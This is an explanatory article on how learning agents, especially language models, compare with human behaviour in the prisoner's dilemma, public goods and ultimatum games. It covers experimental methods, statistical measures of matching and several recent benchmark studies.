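# Comparing Learning Agents with Human Behaviour in Cooperation Games

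## The games, the experiments and the learning agents

Cooperation games are short, artificial exchanges, played for points or money, in which a player's own interest conflicts with that of another player or a group. People have played them in experiments since 1950. In recent years, researchers have had learning agents play the same games and compared their behaviour with that of people. Learning agents are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote for each situation. Most of these comparisons use the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the ultimatum game.

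### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The points below are the usual ones. Bin Tareaf (2026) used them to test twelve language models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
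| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

If the other player cooperates, you earn 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you earn 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more either way, so game theorists call it the dominant choice, and you need to know only your own payoffs to see this. Yet two players who both reason this way earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

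Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If you switch to cooperation while the other player keeps defecting, you drop from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting.

The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the temptation payoff for defecting alone (here 5) must exceed the reward for joint cooperation (3), which must exceed the punishment for joint defection (1), which must exceed the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Some definitions also require the reward to be at least the average of the temptation and sucker payoffs. That average is 2.5 here, so two players cannot do better than steady cooperation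 by taking turns exploiting each other.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment in early 1950. They had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented on a draft of the report that behaviour over a hundred linked rounds does not show what would be rational in a single round, and that people could hardly be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. Human results from either the one-shot or the repeated game are therefore no guide to how an agent should play the other.

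### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group and lets each player choose how much to cooperate. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, illustrates it with four students at a table. Each receives $5 and chooses how much of it to put in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the giver and a total of $1.50 to the other three.

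Laboratories usually use tokens. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran in Zurich, a player's earnings for one round are

$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

where *y* is the number of tokens each player starts with, *g* is the number a player contributes, *n* is the size of the group and *a* is the marginal per-capita return, what each member receives from one token put into the pool. The dilemma exists when *a* is below 1 and *n* times *a* is above 1. Fehr and Gächter set *n* at 4, *y* at 20 and *a* at 0.4. A contributed token therefore costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6.

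If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one keeps everything, the pool holds 60 and each player receives 24 from it. The free rider also keeps the original 20 tokens and so earns 44. A lone contributor does worst, earning 8 while each of the others earns 28. Contributing nothing is the dominant choice for anyone who cares only about their own earnings, and universal free riding is the Nash equilibrium.

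Within a group, a member who contributes less than another earns more, even if both contribute something. In an example from the participant instructions for CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, the pool holds 60 tokens, and a member who put in 15 earns 29 while a member who put in 5 earns 39. Because members can contribute any amount from 0 to 20 tokens, the game measures how much they cooperate as well as whether they do.

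### The ultimatum game

Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, introduced a game with two moves. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say *x* out of 100 points. If the responder accepts, the responder gets *x* and the proposer keeps 100 − *x*. If the responder rejects, both get nothing.

The textbook prediction comes from working backwards. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, since 1 point is better than none. A proposer who foresees this offers 1 point, or even nothing, and keeps the rest.

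Nash equilibrium alone does not give that prediction. Suppose the responder's strategy is to reject anything under 40, and the proposer offers 40. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, and the same is true of almost any other split. But the threat is not believable, because a responder who was actually offered 20 would lose 20 points by rejecting it. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard called subgame perfection, which requires each strategy to be the best available at every point the game could reach. Only the tiny offers meet this standard. Real proposers offered far more, even in the first experiment, where an equal split was the most common proposal, according to Falk's summary in *Experimental and behavioral economics*.

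### How experimenters run the games

The Zurich experiment is fairly typical of laboratory practice. In most sessions Fehr and Gächter seated 24 people at computers, and nobody learned who else was in their group. The instructions called the pool a "project" and did not mention cooperation or free riding. Before playing, participants answered control questions, such as what each member earns if all four contribute 20 tokens. Everyone knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. In some sessions the same four people stayed together throughout, while in others the computer reshuffled the groups every round, which let people gain experience without giving them a reason to build a reputation. At the end the experimenters converted the points into Swiss francs and paid in cash.

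Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, argue that these customs reduce participants' uncertainty about the experiment. With a precise script, participants know what they can do, and repetition lets them learn how the situation works. Payment by results makes clear that the aim is to earn as much as possible. The ban on deceiving participants, which economists enforce far more strictly than psychologists do, limits second-guessing about the experiment's real purpose. Neutral wording keeps outside associations from influencing the choice. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, cites an experiment in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called "The Community Game" than when it was called "The Wall Street Game". Gneezy also gives a replication rate of 61% for economics experiments against 36% for psychology, and thinks the stricter procedures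 probably explain the gap.

Vernon Smith, a founder of experimental economics, argued in 1976 that cash rewards also let the experimenter fix what each outcome is worth to a participant. Gneezy objects that people bring their own motives into the laboratory, and in cooperation games those motives are much of what the experimenter wants to find. The proof that defection dominates shows only that defecting earns a player more points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who values each of the other's points at more than two thirds of one of their own does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Human cooperation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that someone has misunderstood the rules.

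Some data sets come from outside the laboratory. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) compared models with more than five hundred visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who played on tablets, chose between two colours and won lottery tickets.

Single experiments can give quite different results. Ledyard counted twelve design choices in the four-student example, from the number of players to whether they may talk, and reported that, for each, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect. Even with only two options for each choice, there are 4,096 possible designs.

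A meta-analysis pools many such studies. Researchers collect the experiments that meet stated criteria, convert the results to a common scale, such as the share of tokens contributed, and average them, usually giving more weight to larger or more precise studies. They can also check whether a feature such as a higher marginal per-capita return goes with higher contributions across all the studies. Bin Tareaf takes human figures for the ultimatum game from this kind of work, with a mean offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. For punishment in the public goods game, Bin Tareaf relies on a single experiment and labels it as such. A pooled average is steadier than one laboratory's result, but it combines many game designs, and an agent plays only one.

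### Three kinds of learning agent

The payoff learner is the simplest. It keeps a running score for each action, adds whatever the action earns to that score, and chooses between actions in proportion to their scores. If cooperating has earned it 30 points so far and defecting 60, it defects two times in three. It has no model of the other player and does not need the rules of the game. The economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev developed the best-known version in the 1990s to predict how people's choices shift over the rounds of an experiment.

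A deep reinforcement learner has a neural network in place of the scores. The network takes in what the agent can observe, such as the last few moves, and outputs a probability for each action. The agent trains by playing a very large number of games, often against copies of itself. After each batch of games, an algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The network usually starts from random settings, with no experience of people and no notion of fairness. The agent's eventual behaviour depends heavily on its training partners and on the reward researchers specify, which may include other players' earnings as well as its own.

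A language-model agent is trained extensively before it plays its first game. Developers start with a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. They then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, using example answers and ratings of its replies. Some developers also train it into a reasoning model by rewarding it for reaching correct answers, after working at length, to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming.

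To have such a model play, researchers write a program that sends it the rules and the record of earlier rounds as text, reads a move from the reply and works out the payoffs. The model normally does not change during the game, so it can react to a partner's earlier defection only if the text includes it. Replies also vary from run to run, so Cera Palatsi and colleagues had each model play every game 20 times and recorded the share of cooperative choices. They told the models that each point was worth 10 euros, but the models received no money, unlike people in experiments that pay participants.

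Payoff learners and deep reinforcement learners learn to play from rewards in the game. A language model learns mostly from text and from later training that has little to do with points in a prisoner's dilemma. How this affects its play is hard to predict, because the text contains both examples of human behaviour and textbook solutions. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that human writing contains patterns of human decision-making, which a model may reproduce. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, stresses that the same writing includes textbooks and exam answers with the games already solved, and argues that a model retrieves those solutions and so misses the ways people depart from them. Some results in Teo's own survey of fifteen studies don't fit this argument, because models generally cooperated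 more than people in the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook answer is to defect.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues found both tendencies when they tested three small open models on 121 two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Llama's cooperation rates correlated at 0.89 with the human rates (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Qwen's came closest to the Nash equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93. The researchers suggest that Qwen's training data may have included more game theory or that Qwen may reason better about payoffs, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

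### Two purposes of the comparison

Some researchers want agents that can stand in for people in experiments. Human experiments need recruitment, scheduling and pay, whereas a program can run thousands of games overnight. A model that plays like people could help researchers pilot a new design or forecast its result. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play 320 games that the Barcelona visitors never faced, and registered a plan for testing the predictions on people. Because the aim here is only to match human behaviour, an agent that is kinder than people is as inaccurate as one that is greedier by the same amount.

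Other researchers use the human data as a baseline for measuring what an agent has learned. People increasingly let language models act for them in fields such as medicine, law and education, and the games offer a way to measure how such an agent treats others. An agent that contributes more to a public good than people do may be a very good colleague even though it is a poor stand-in for them, so these researchers don't aim for a match with human play.

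When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they guided the model through the reasoning step by step and used a second model to discard replies with logical errors. This is ordinary calibration if the aim is to build a stand-in for human players, but it leaves open which of the two results reflects how Llama is inclined to treat a partner.

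## What counts as matching human behaviour

Llama's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the Barcelona visitors, but a high correlation doesn't mean that they cooperated equally often. The correlation would have been 1 even if Llama had cooperated exactly 20 percentage points more often than the visitors in every game. It is also calculated from one average per game, so it leaves out how much individual visitors differed from each other.

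An agent can match people on one feature of their behaviour and differ from them on another. The simplest feature to compare is the average level, such as the mean contribution to a public good. Researchers can also compare the full distribution of choices, how behaviour changes over the rounds, how players respond to each other's choices, and how they react when the experimenter changes the rules of the game, for example by letting players punish free riders.

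### Averages and distributions

In a hypothetical example, two large groups play the public goods game with 20 tokens per player. In the split group, half the players contribute nothing and half contribute everything. In the moderate group, everyone contributes 10. Both groups average 10 tokens, so a comparison of means would find no difference, even though half of the split group are free riders and the moderate group has none.

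Statisticians measure such differences by working out, for every possible contribution, what share of each group gave that much or less.

| Tokens contributed | 0 or less | 9 or less | 10 or less | 19 or less | 20 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Split group** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| **Moderate group** | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gap** | 50 points | 50 points | 50 points | 50 points | 0 points |

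The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest of these gaps, here 50 percentage points, or 0.5. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when everyone in one group contributes less than everyone in the other.

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of tokens by which players would have to change their contributions to turn one group into the other, using the smallest changes that will do it. In the split group, half the players would have to go up by 10 tokens and the other half down by 10, so the distance is 10 tokens. Adding up the gaps for every whole number from 0 to 19 gives the same answer, 20 × 0.5. If *F(k)* and *G(k)* are the shares of the two groups that contributed *k* tokens or less, then

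$$KS = \max_k |F(k)-G(k)| \qquad\qquad W = \sum_{k=0}^{19} |F(k)-G(k)|$$

The two measures can give very different results. If everyone in one group contributes 9 tokens and everyone in another contributes 10, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 token. If the contributions are instead 0 and 20, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is still 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 20 tokens. The Wasserstein distance therefore better reflects how far an agent is from human behaviour, although its size depends on the scale of the game.

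Bin Tareaf, studying the 11–20 game, removed that dependence by dividing the distance by the width of the scale. In this game, two players each request a whole number of points from 11 to 20. Each receives the number they requested, plus 20 points if it is exactly one below the other player's request. The choices of one model, Qwen3-32B, had a scaled distance of 0.062 from the human choices, or a little over half a point. The same model was further from people in the first round of the public goods game, where it put only 15% of its tokens into the pool and people put in about half.

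### Trends, rules and institutions

Many of the best-known human results concern change over time, which a distribution from a single moment can't show. In repeated public goods games, people typically contribute about half their tokens at first and then less and less. In Bin Tareaf's comparison, eight of the eleven models with enough data started close to the human average, but none finished close to it.

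An agent may reproduce the whole human curve for a different reason than people do. Suppose a program contributes 10 tokens in the first round, 9 in the second, 8 in the third and so on, whatever the other players do. Its average contribution could closely follow the human one. But many people are conditional cooperators, and their contributions fall because they react to one another. If an experimenter placed both among partners who contributed 20 tokens every round, the people would tend to contribute more, while the program would still reduce its contribution each round. The strategy method shows such rules more directly, because players state in advance what they would do for each possible choice by the others.

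Rejection rates in the ultimatum game have the same problem. A responder who accepts anything and a responder who insists on at least 40 points out of 100 both have a rejection rate of zero if every proposer offers 50. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the models a fixed schedule of nine offers, from 10 points to 50, to find each model's acceptance threshold.

A change of institution is a harder test, because the agent has to respond correctly to incentives that were absent before. It also matters most to anyone who wants to forecast the effect of a new rule with agents. In human experiments, the option to punish free riders raises contributions, but in Bin Tareaf's runs it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison.

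An agent can match people on a harder feature and still fail to match them on an easier one. For example, it might raise its contributions by as much as people do when punishment becomes available, but start from a much higher level. The average level is still worth checking, if only because it is the one human figure that almost every experiment reports.

### How close is close enough

An agent's average will rarely equal the human average exactly, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a match. The usual significance test can show that two averages differ, but it is poorly suited to showing that they match. With little enough data, almost any agent would pass, because the researcher may have run too few games to detect a difference.

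Unlike a standard test for a difference, an equivalence test assumes that the agent doesn't match human behaviour unless the data show that it does. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as a match, then runs the agent and calculates a range of plausible values for the true difference. The agent passes only if the whole range lies inside the margin. Too little data produces a wide range, which makes a pass less likely.

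Bin Tareaf built these tests into SILICA, the benchmark that produced the results above. In August 2026 Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in 9,115 runs across five settings: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game with and without punishment, a set of bargaining games that includes the ultimatum game, the 11–20 game, and a naming game about forming conventions. The margin was 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers and 10 for public goods contributions, or 2 tokens out of 20. To pass, a model's 90% confidence interval for the difference had to lie entirely within the margin.

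In the first round of the public goods game, Llama 3.1 8B contributed 55% of its tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across 30 runs. The confidence interval runs from about 52% to 58%, so the difference from the human figure of 50% is probably between 2 and 8 points. Llama passes because this range is within the 10-point margin, even though the difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary test. Qwen2.5-7B contributed 40%, with no measurable variation between runs, and also passes because it is exactly 10 points below the human figure. Both models would have failed with a 5-point margin.

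The width of a margin depends on how much error the researcher can tolerate. Statistics can't settle that, so it matters that the researcher chooses the margin before seeing the results. Bin Tareaf posted the margins publicly about three hours before the first run. That rules out adjusting them to suit these runs, but it doesn't show that 10 points is the right tolerance for every purpose.

A model can also pass while playing quite unlike humans. Qwen3-14B contributed an average of exactly half its tokens in the first round of every run, so it matched the human mean perfectly but showed none of the variation between human groups.

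### SILICA's ladder of claims

Bin Tareaf then graded how well the results supported claims about language-model agents in general, such as the claim that their contributions decline over the rounds. A claim is exploratory, the lowest tier, if it holds in at least one model under the standard instructions. It is robust if the effect has the same direction as in humans in at least 80% of the versions with changed wording and set-up, in at least three model families, and does not reverse when new payoffs make the human result unprofitable. The top tier, transferable, also requires a pass on the equivalence test and transcripts that fit the mechanism found in human experiments.

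Only one claim, that agents form conventions, reached the middle tier, and none reached the top. In the naming game, 24 agents meet in random pairs and each proposes one of ten names. They have a convention once at least 95% of the last 50 meetings have produced a match. Ten of the twelve models formed one, and seven of those, from three families, met the stability requirement. The claim did not reach the top tier because the models agreed on a name two to 28 times faster than a classical simulation of the process, so the mechanism did not match. Players in this game gain by agreeing and have no reason to exploit each other. Every claim about the three cooperation games stayed at the exploratory tier.

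The ladder deserves less weight than the margins because Bin Tareaf did not include it in the plan posted before the runs. A single model also cannot reach the ladder's middle tier on its own. If one model played exactly like people in every version of a game and the other eleven did not, the claim would remain exploratory. That is sensible for general statements about language models, but a researcher who wants one model to stand in for people should look at the models individually. All twelve were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so they are a poor guide to how the strongest current models play.

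### The behavioural Turing test of 2023

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, used a different standard of success, based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. They gave two OpenAI models from March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the instructions that people had received in six games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the ultimatum game. Each model played every role at least 30 times, for imaginary money. The human choices came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played on the teaching platform MobLab Classroom between 2015 and 2023.

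Mei and colleagues tested the models without human judges. For each role, they drew one of the model's choices and one human choice at random, then checked which was more common among people. The more common choice won, and equally common choices tied. When both choices came from people, each side won 39.5% of the comparisons. GPT-4 won 45.2% and lost 31.3%, while GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 passed the test and GPT-3.5 failed.

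This scoring can give odd results in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first round 54.9% of people defected and 45.1% cooperated, so defection beats cooperation in any draw. A randomly chosen person beats another by defecting when the other cooperates, which happens in 0.549 × 0.451, or 24.8%, of draws. A program that always defects would win 45.1% of its draws and tie the rest. It would score better than people do because it never cooperates, even though 45.1% of people did. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a program that always makes the most common human choice can only win or tie. They add that a judge who also knew how the program played would pick it out every time.

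GPT-4 had the opposite problem in this game. It cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds and won only 3.8% of its draws. It passed overall because its choices in other games were more typical of people.

A score above the human one is therefore a reason for suspicion. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of Turing tests in general, a machine should never outperform people, and 50% is the best possible result. The behavioural version allows ties, so the equivalent target is to win 39.5% of the time and lose 39.5% of the time. Turing's original set-up has since produced a clearer result, but about conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that people could not reliably distinguish three suitably prompted systems from a human. This is little evidence of how those systems would treat a partner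 in a prisoner's dilemma.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, repeated the behavioural test with five newer chatbots and added the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each was from the human distribution. Llama 3.1 405B won 46.4% of its draws, the most of the five, yet three of the other four were closer to the human distribution. Distances from people ranged from 20.5 to 24.0, while Llama and Mistral Large 2 were only 4.5 apart. Of all the versions tested, an older GPT-3.5 model matched people most closely, which Xie and colleagues attributed to its more varied choices. These distances would be easier to interpret if compared with the distance between two human samples, such as students from two countries.

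A chatbot may not need to match the distribution of human choices, because the human data mostly contain one choice from each of many people, whereas a chatbot's data contain many choices from one model. A single person who answered the same question 30 times might be just as consistent as GPT-4. Mei and colleagues therefore do not treat the narrower spread of a chatbot's choices as evidence that it is unlike a person. This seems right if the aim is to find out whether the chatbot could pass for one of the players. However, a researcher who wants 30 runs to stand in for 30 people needs the human spread, which GPT-4 did not produce.

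Mei and colleagues also looked for a motive that would explain the choices. They supposed that a player maximises

$$b \times \text{own payoff} + (1-b) \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

and looked for the value of *b* that predicted behaviour with the smallest error. A value of 1 means complete selfishness, and 0.5 means that both players' earnings count equally. The best value was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. These figures are close, but they are averages too. People's choices varied more and fitted the equal weighting less well, and in the ultimatum game the best-fitting value was 1.

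### Problems with the human benchmark

The human data can also be flawed. Many benchmarks are published means, and a reader can't tell from a mean of 10 tokens whether the group was split or moderate. Raw choices allow a much closer comparison, but they usually come from one experiment or platform, with its own payoffs and instructions. SILICA mostly uses summary figures, and three of its seven human values rest on a single experiment. Copying figures from papers also introduces errors. During the work, Bin Tareaf found and corrected two wrong entries in the human distribution for the 11–20 game.

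Whether an agent matches human behaviour also depends on which people it is compared with. According to Bin Tareaf, the experiments behind SILICA drew overwhelmingly on Western samples, mainly university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. MobLab's players came from 59 countries, but 8,687 of the 15,236 sessions took place in the United States. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants, and Mengel's summary for the LSE Business Review gives the number of countries as six. Offers and rejections in the ultimatum game vary considerably between cultures. The usual benchmark therefore represents a narrow part of humanity, and an agent that misses it may still play like people elsewhere.

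A human benchmark can also come from a different game than the one the agents played. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% for 25 models, mostly in ten-round games. Affonso compares these rates with a human average of about 37%, which places people near the middle of the models' range. But the human average comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and Nash warned against this mismatch in his comment on the first experiment.

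Mengel distinguished the risk of cooperating, which is the loss a player suffers if the other defects, from the temptation to defect, which is the gain from defecting against someone who cooperates. In the payoffs given earlier, the risk is 1 point and the temptation is 2. An index of risk best explained why cooperation varied between one-shot games, while an index of temptation best explained the variation between repeated games with a known end. The same change in payoffs can therefore affect cooperation much more in one design than in the other, so no fixed correction would turn the 37% into a benchmark for ten rounds.

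Another mismatch is that Affonso tested the nine frontier models only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or always defecting, while people in an ordinary experiment play against other people, whose behaviour changes in response to their own. Over ten rounds, an agent that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move cooperates 100% of the time with a partner who always cooperates and 10% of the time with one who always defects. Its average across such partners depends mostly on how many of each the researcher included.

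The mix of designs behind a pooled average has also changed over the decades. Balliet, Spadaro and colleagues, who built a database of human cooperation experiments, show that early researchers mostly used repeated games and that one-shot games became much more common from the 1990s. The problem also affects SILICA, whose models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf compares their cooperation with a range of 20% to 50% from Mengel's meta-analysis, which covers both one-shot and repeated games.

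## Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

When two people play a prisoner's dilemma once and anonymously, cooperating can't earn either of them a reputation or a favour in return. A player who wants only points has no reason to cooperate, yet many people do. Researchers often cite an average cooperation rate of about 37%, the figure Affonso used, but rates in individual experiments have been well above and below that.

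Much of the variation in cooperation rates comes from the payoffs. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 people in California each made a single choice for real money. A lone defector earned $7, a lone cooperator $1, and two defectors $2 each. Two cooperators earned $3, $4, $5 or $6 each, depending on the session, and the cooperation rates were 23%, 34%, 51% and 60% respectively. Defecting was the dominant choice in all four versions.

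Cooperation rates can differ even when the payoffs are the same. Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found 75% cooperation among 48 students in Potsdam, while an earlier experiment by Croson with the same payoffs found 55%. Each Potsdam student made one choice that applied to ten partners at once, which may have affected the result.

### Risk, temptation and the gain from cooperating

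Mengel's meta-analysis measures the incentives with three indices. If *T* is the temptation payoff, *R* the reward, *P* the punishment and *S* the sucker payoff, they are

$$\text{risk} = \frac{P-S}{P} \qquad \text{temptation} = \frac{T-R}{T} \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{R-P}{R}$$

Efficiency here means how much two players gain if they both cooperate rather than both defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, risk is 1, temptation is 0.4 and efficiency is 0.67.

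Across 73 games that people played once or with changing partners, average cooperation was about 2.6 percentage points lower for every 0.1 of extra risk and 2.9 points higher for every 0.1 of extra efficiency. Temptation made almost no difference. In the summary for the LSE Business Review, Mengel illustrated this with the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A finalist whose rival steals gets nothing whether they split or steal, so splitting carries no risk. Contestants split surprisingly often despite the large temptation.

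The estimated effect of risk depended on which games were included. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed Mengel's data without the games that were not strict prisoner's dilemmas, for example because the punishment and sucker payoffs were equal. They also excluded games in which one player exploiting the other produced at least as many points in total as mutual cooperation. In the remaining 36 games, the estimated effect of risk was less than a fifth of its original size and no longer statistically significant. These exclusions removed half the data, so the re-analysis alone can't show that risk is unimportant.

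Gächter and colleagues therefore ran experiments with eight games that combined low and high values of each index. Students in Nottingham and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, played all eight without learning any results between games. Another 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers played only one game each. The table shows the average cooperation rate across the four games at each index value.

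| | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low risk / high risk** | 38% / 36% | 50% / 48% | 56% / 55% |
| **Low temptation / high temptation** | 41% / 33% | 54% / 44% | 56% / 55% |
| **Low efficiency / high efficiency** | 32% / 42% | 46% / 52% | 52% / 59% |

Risk had no significant effect on cooperation in any of the three samples. Temptation had an effect only among people who played several games and could compare them. Efficiency raised cooperation in all three samples, so it is the safest of the three effects to test an agent against. The results of Charness and colleagues are consistent with an efficiency effect, but a larger reward for mutual cooperation also lowers the temptation to defect, so their experiment can't separate the two.

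### Why people cooperate at all

The simplest explanation is that people care about what the other player earns. In the $6 version of the Californian game, cooperating with a cooperator costs $1 and gives the other player $5, so a player who values each of the other's dollars at 20 cents or more will do it. In the $3 version, cooperating costs $4 and gives the other player $2, so a player would have to value each of the other's dollars at $2 or more. Concern for others therefore predicts that cooperation rises with the reward, as it did.

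Generosity has more trouble explaining what people expect of each other. Cooperating with a defector costs $1 and gives the other player $5 in all four versions. In the $3 version, then, a moderately generous player should cooperate when expecting defection and defect when expecting cooperation. But across the whole experiment, cooperators expected more cooperation from others than defectors did.

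That pattern fits reciprocity better. In the theory of reciprocity that the economist Matthew Rabin formalised in 1993, people will give up money to be kind to someone they believe is being kind to them. In the experiments with eight games, the rank correlation between cooperating and expecting cooperation was 0.48 among the students and 0.41 among the online workers. Among the Potsdam students it was only 0.14 and not statistically significant. It was 0.40 in a second group who could choose how many of their ten partners to cooperate with, perhaps because the first group's all-or-nothing choice left little room to act on their expectations.

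None of these correlations shows whether beliefs influence choices or choices influence beliefs. People who have decided to cooperate may expect others to do the same because they assume others are like them, or because they want to justify their choice. Charness and colleagues think that beliefs and choices probably affect each other.

Some participants may cooperate because they do not notice that defecting pays more, but confusion is unlikely to explain all the cooperation. If everyone chose at random, about half would cooperate whatever the payoffs, whereas the Californian rates ranged from 23% to 60%. Gächter and colleagues required participants to answer eight questions correctly about who would earn what before they could choose, and between 28% and 64% still cooperated, depending on the game and sample. Capraro (2018) analysed 10,951 choices by Americans who had all passed four comprehension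 questions and found that women cooperated more than men, which is hard to explain by a misreading of the rules. In the Californian experiment, people with higher cognitive skills cooperated more, even though they expected less cooperation from others.

Some confusion may remain, because a person can read every payoff correctly and still not notice that defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Croson found that asking people to predict the other player's move before choosing their own reduced cooperation by about 30%, perhaps because the question led some of them to notice this. A mixture of reciprocity and a preference for outcomes that are good for both players fits the evidence best, since neither confusion nor plain generosity can account for most human cooperation.

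### The Barcelona experiment

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues tested 121 payoff combinations at the DAU games festival in Barcelona in December 2014, whereas most experiments cover a handful. Their participants were 31 years old on average, and nearly two thirds were female. A tablet matched each participant with a random opponent and a random set of payoffs, and the two players chose simultaneously.

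Two cooperators always earned 10 points each and two defectors 5 each. The sucker payoff *S* could be any whole number from 0 to 10, and the temptation payoff *T* any whole number from 5 to 15. Only some of the resulting games are prisoner's dilemmas.

| Game | Payoffs | Number of games | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmony game** | *T* below 10, *S* above 5 | 25 | Both cooperate |
| **Stag hunt** | *T* below 10, *S* below 5 | 25 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
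| **Snowdrift game** | *T* above 10, *S* above 5 | 25 | A mixture of cooperation and defection |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | *T* above 10, *S* below 5 | 25 | Both defect |

The other 21 games lie on the borders between these types.

The results form a cooperation matrix, a grid with *T* along one side and *S* along the other. Each cell gives the share of players who cooperated in that game. Visitors cooperated 48% of the time overall. They cooperated most in harmony games where *S* was at least as large as *T*, because a cooperator in those games could never earn less than the other player. Rates in the other games were fairly similar, and only slightly lower in the prisoner's dilemmas. Many visitors seem to have followed simple rules, such as cooperating only when doing so could not leave them with less than the other player.

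### The same games with language models

Cera Palatsi and colleagues built a matrix for each of three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and a fourth for the Nash equilibrium. When a game had more than one equilibrium, they chose between them by simulating a population in which half the members cooperate at first and the choice with the higher payoff spreads. In the table below, the typical gap is the square root of the average squared difference from the human rates.

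| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical gap from people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points | 0.77 |
| **Qwen** | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points | 0.93 |
| **Mistral** | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points | 0.60 |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points | – |

The Nash equilibrium's average cooperation rate is closest to the human average of 48%, but its predictions for individual games typically have the largest gap from human behaviour. In most games it predicts either full cooperation or none, while human cooperation rates fall in between. Llama predicted the human matrix best on both of the other measures.

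Llama's correlation of 0.89 with human behaviour is less impressive given that the equilibrium reaches 0.78. The equilibrium does so even though it predicts no cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, which is badly wrong about people, because the grid also contains many games in which cooperating is obviously sensible. Only about a fifth of the games are prisoner's dilemmas, so Llama could match human behaviour well across the whole grid and still misjudge how often people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas.

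Cera Palatsi and colleagues also had to revise the prompt substantially to get this match. When given the original human instructions, the models chatted instead of comparing payoffs. The researchers cut the background information, stressed that the game had only one round, and replaced words such as "opponent", which seemed to trigger textbook game theory reasoning. The models had also treated the games as contests and defected to beat the other player, even in harmony games, so the new prompt explained that relative scores did not affect the prize.

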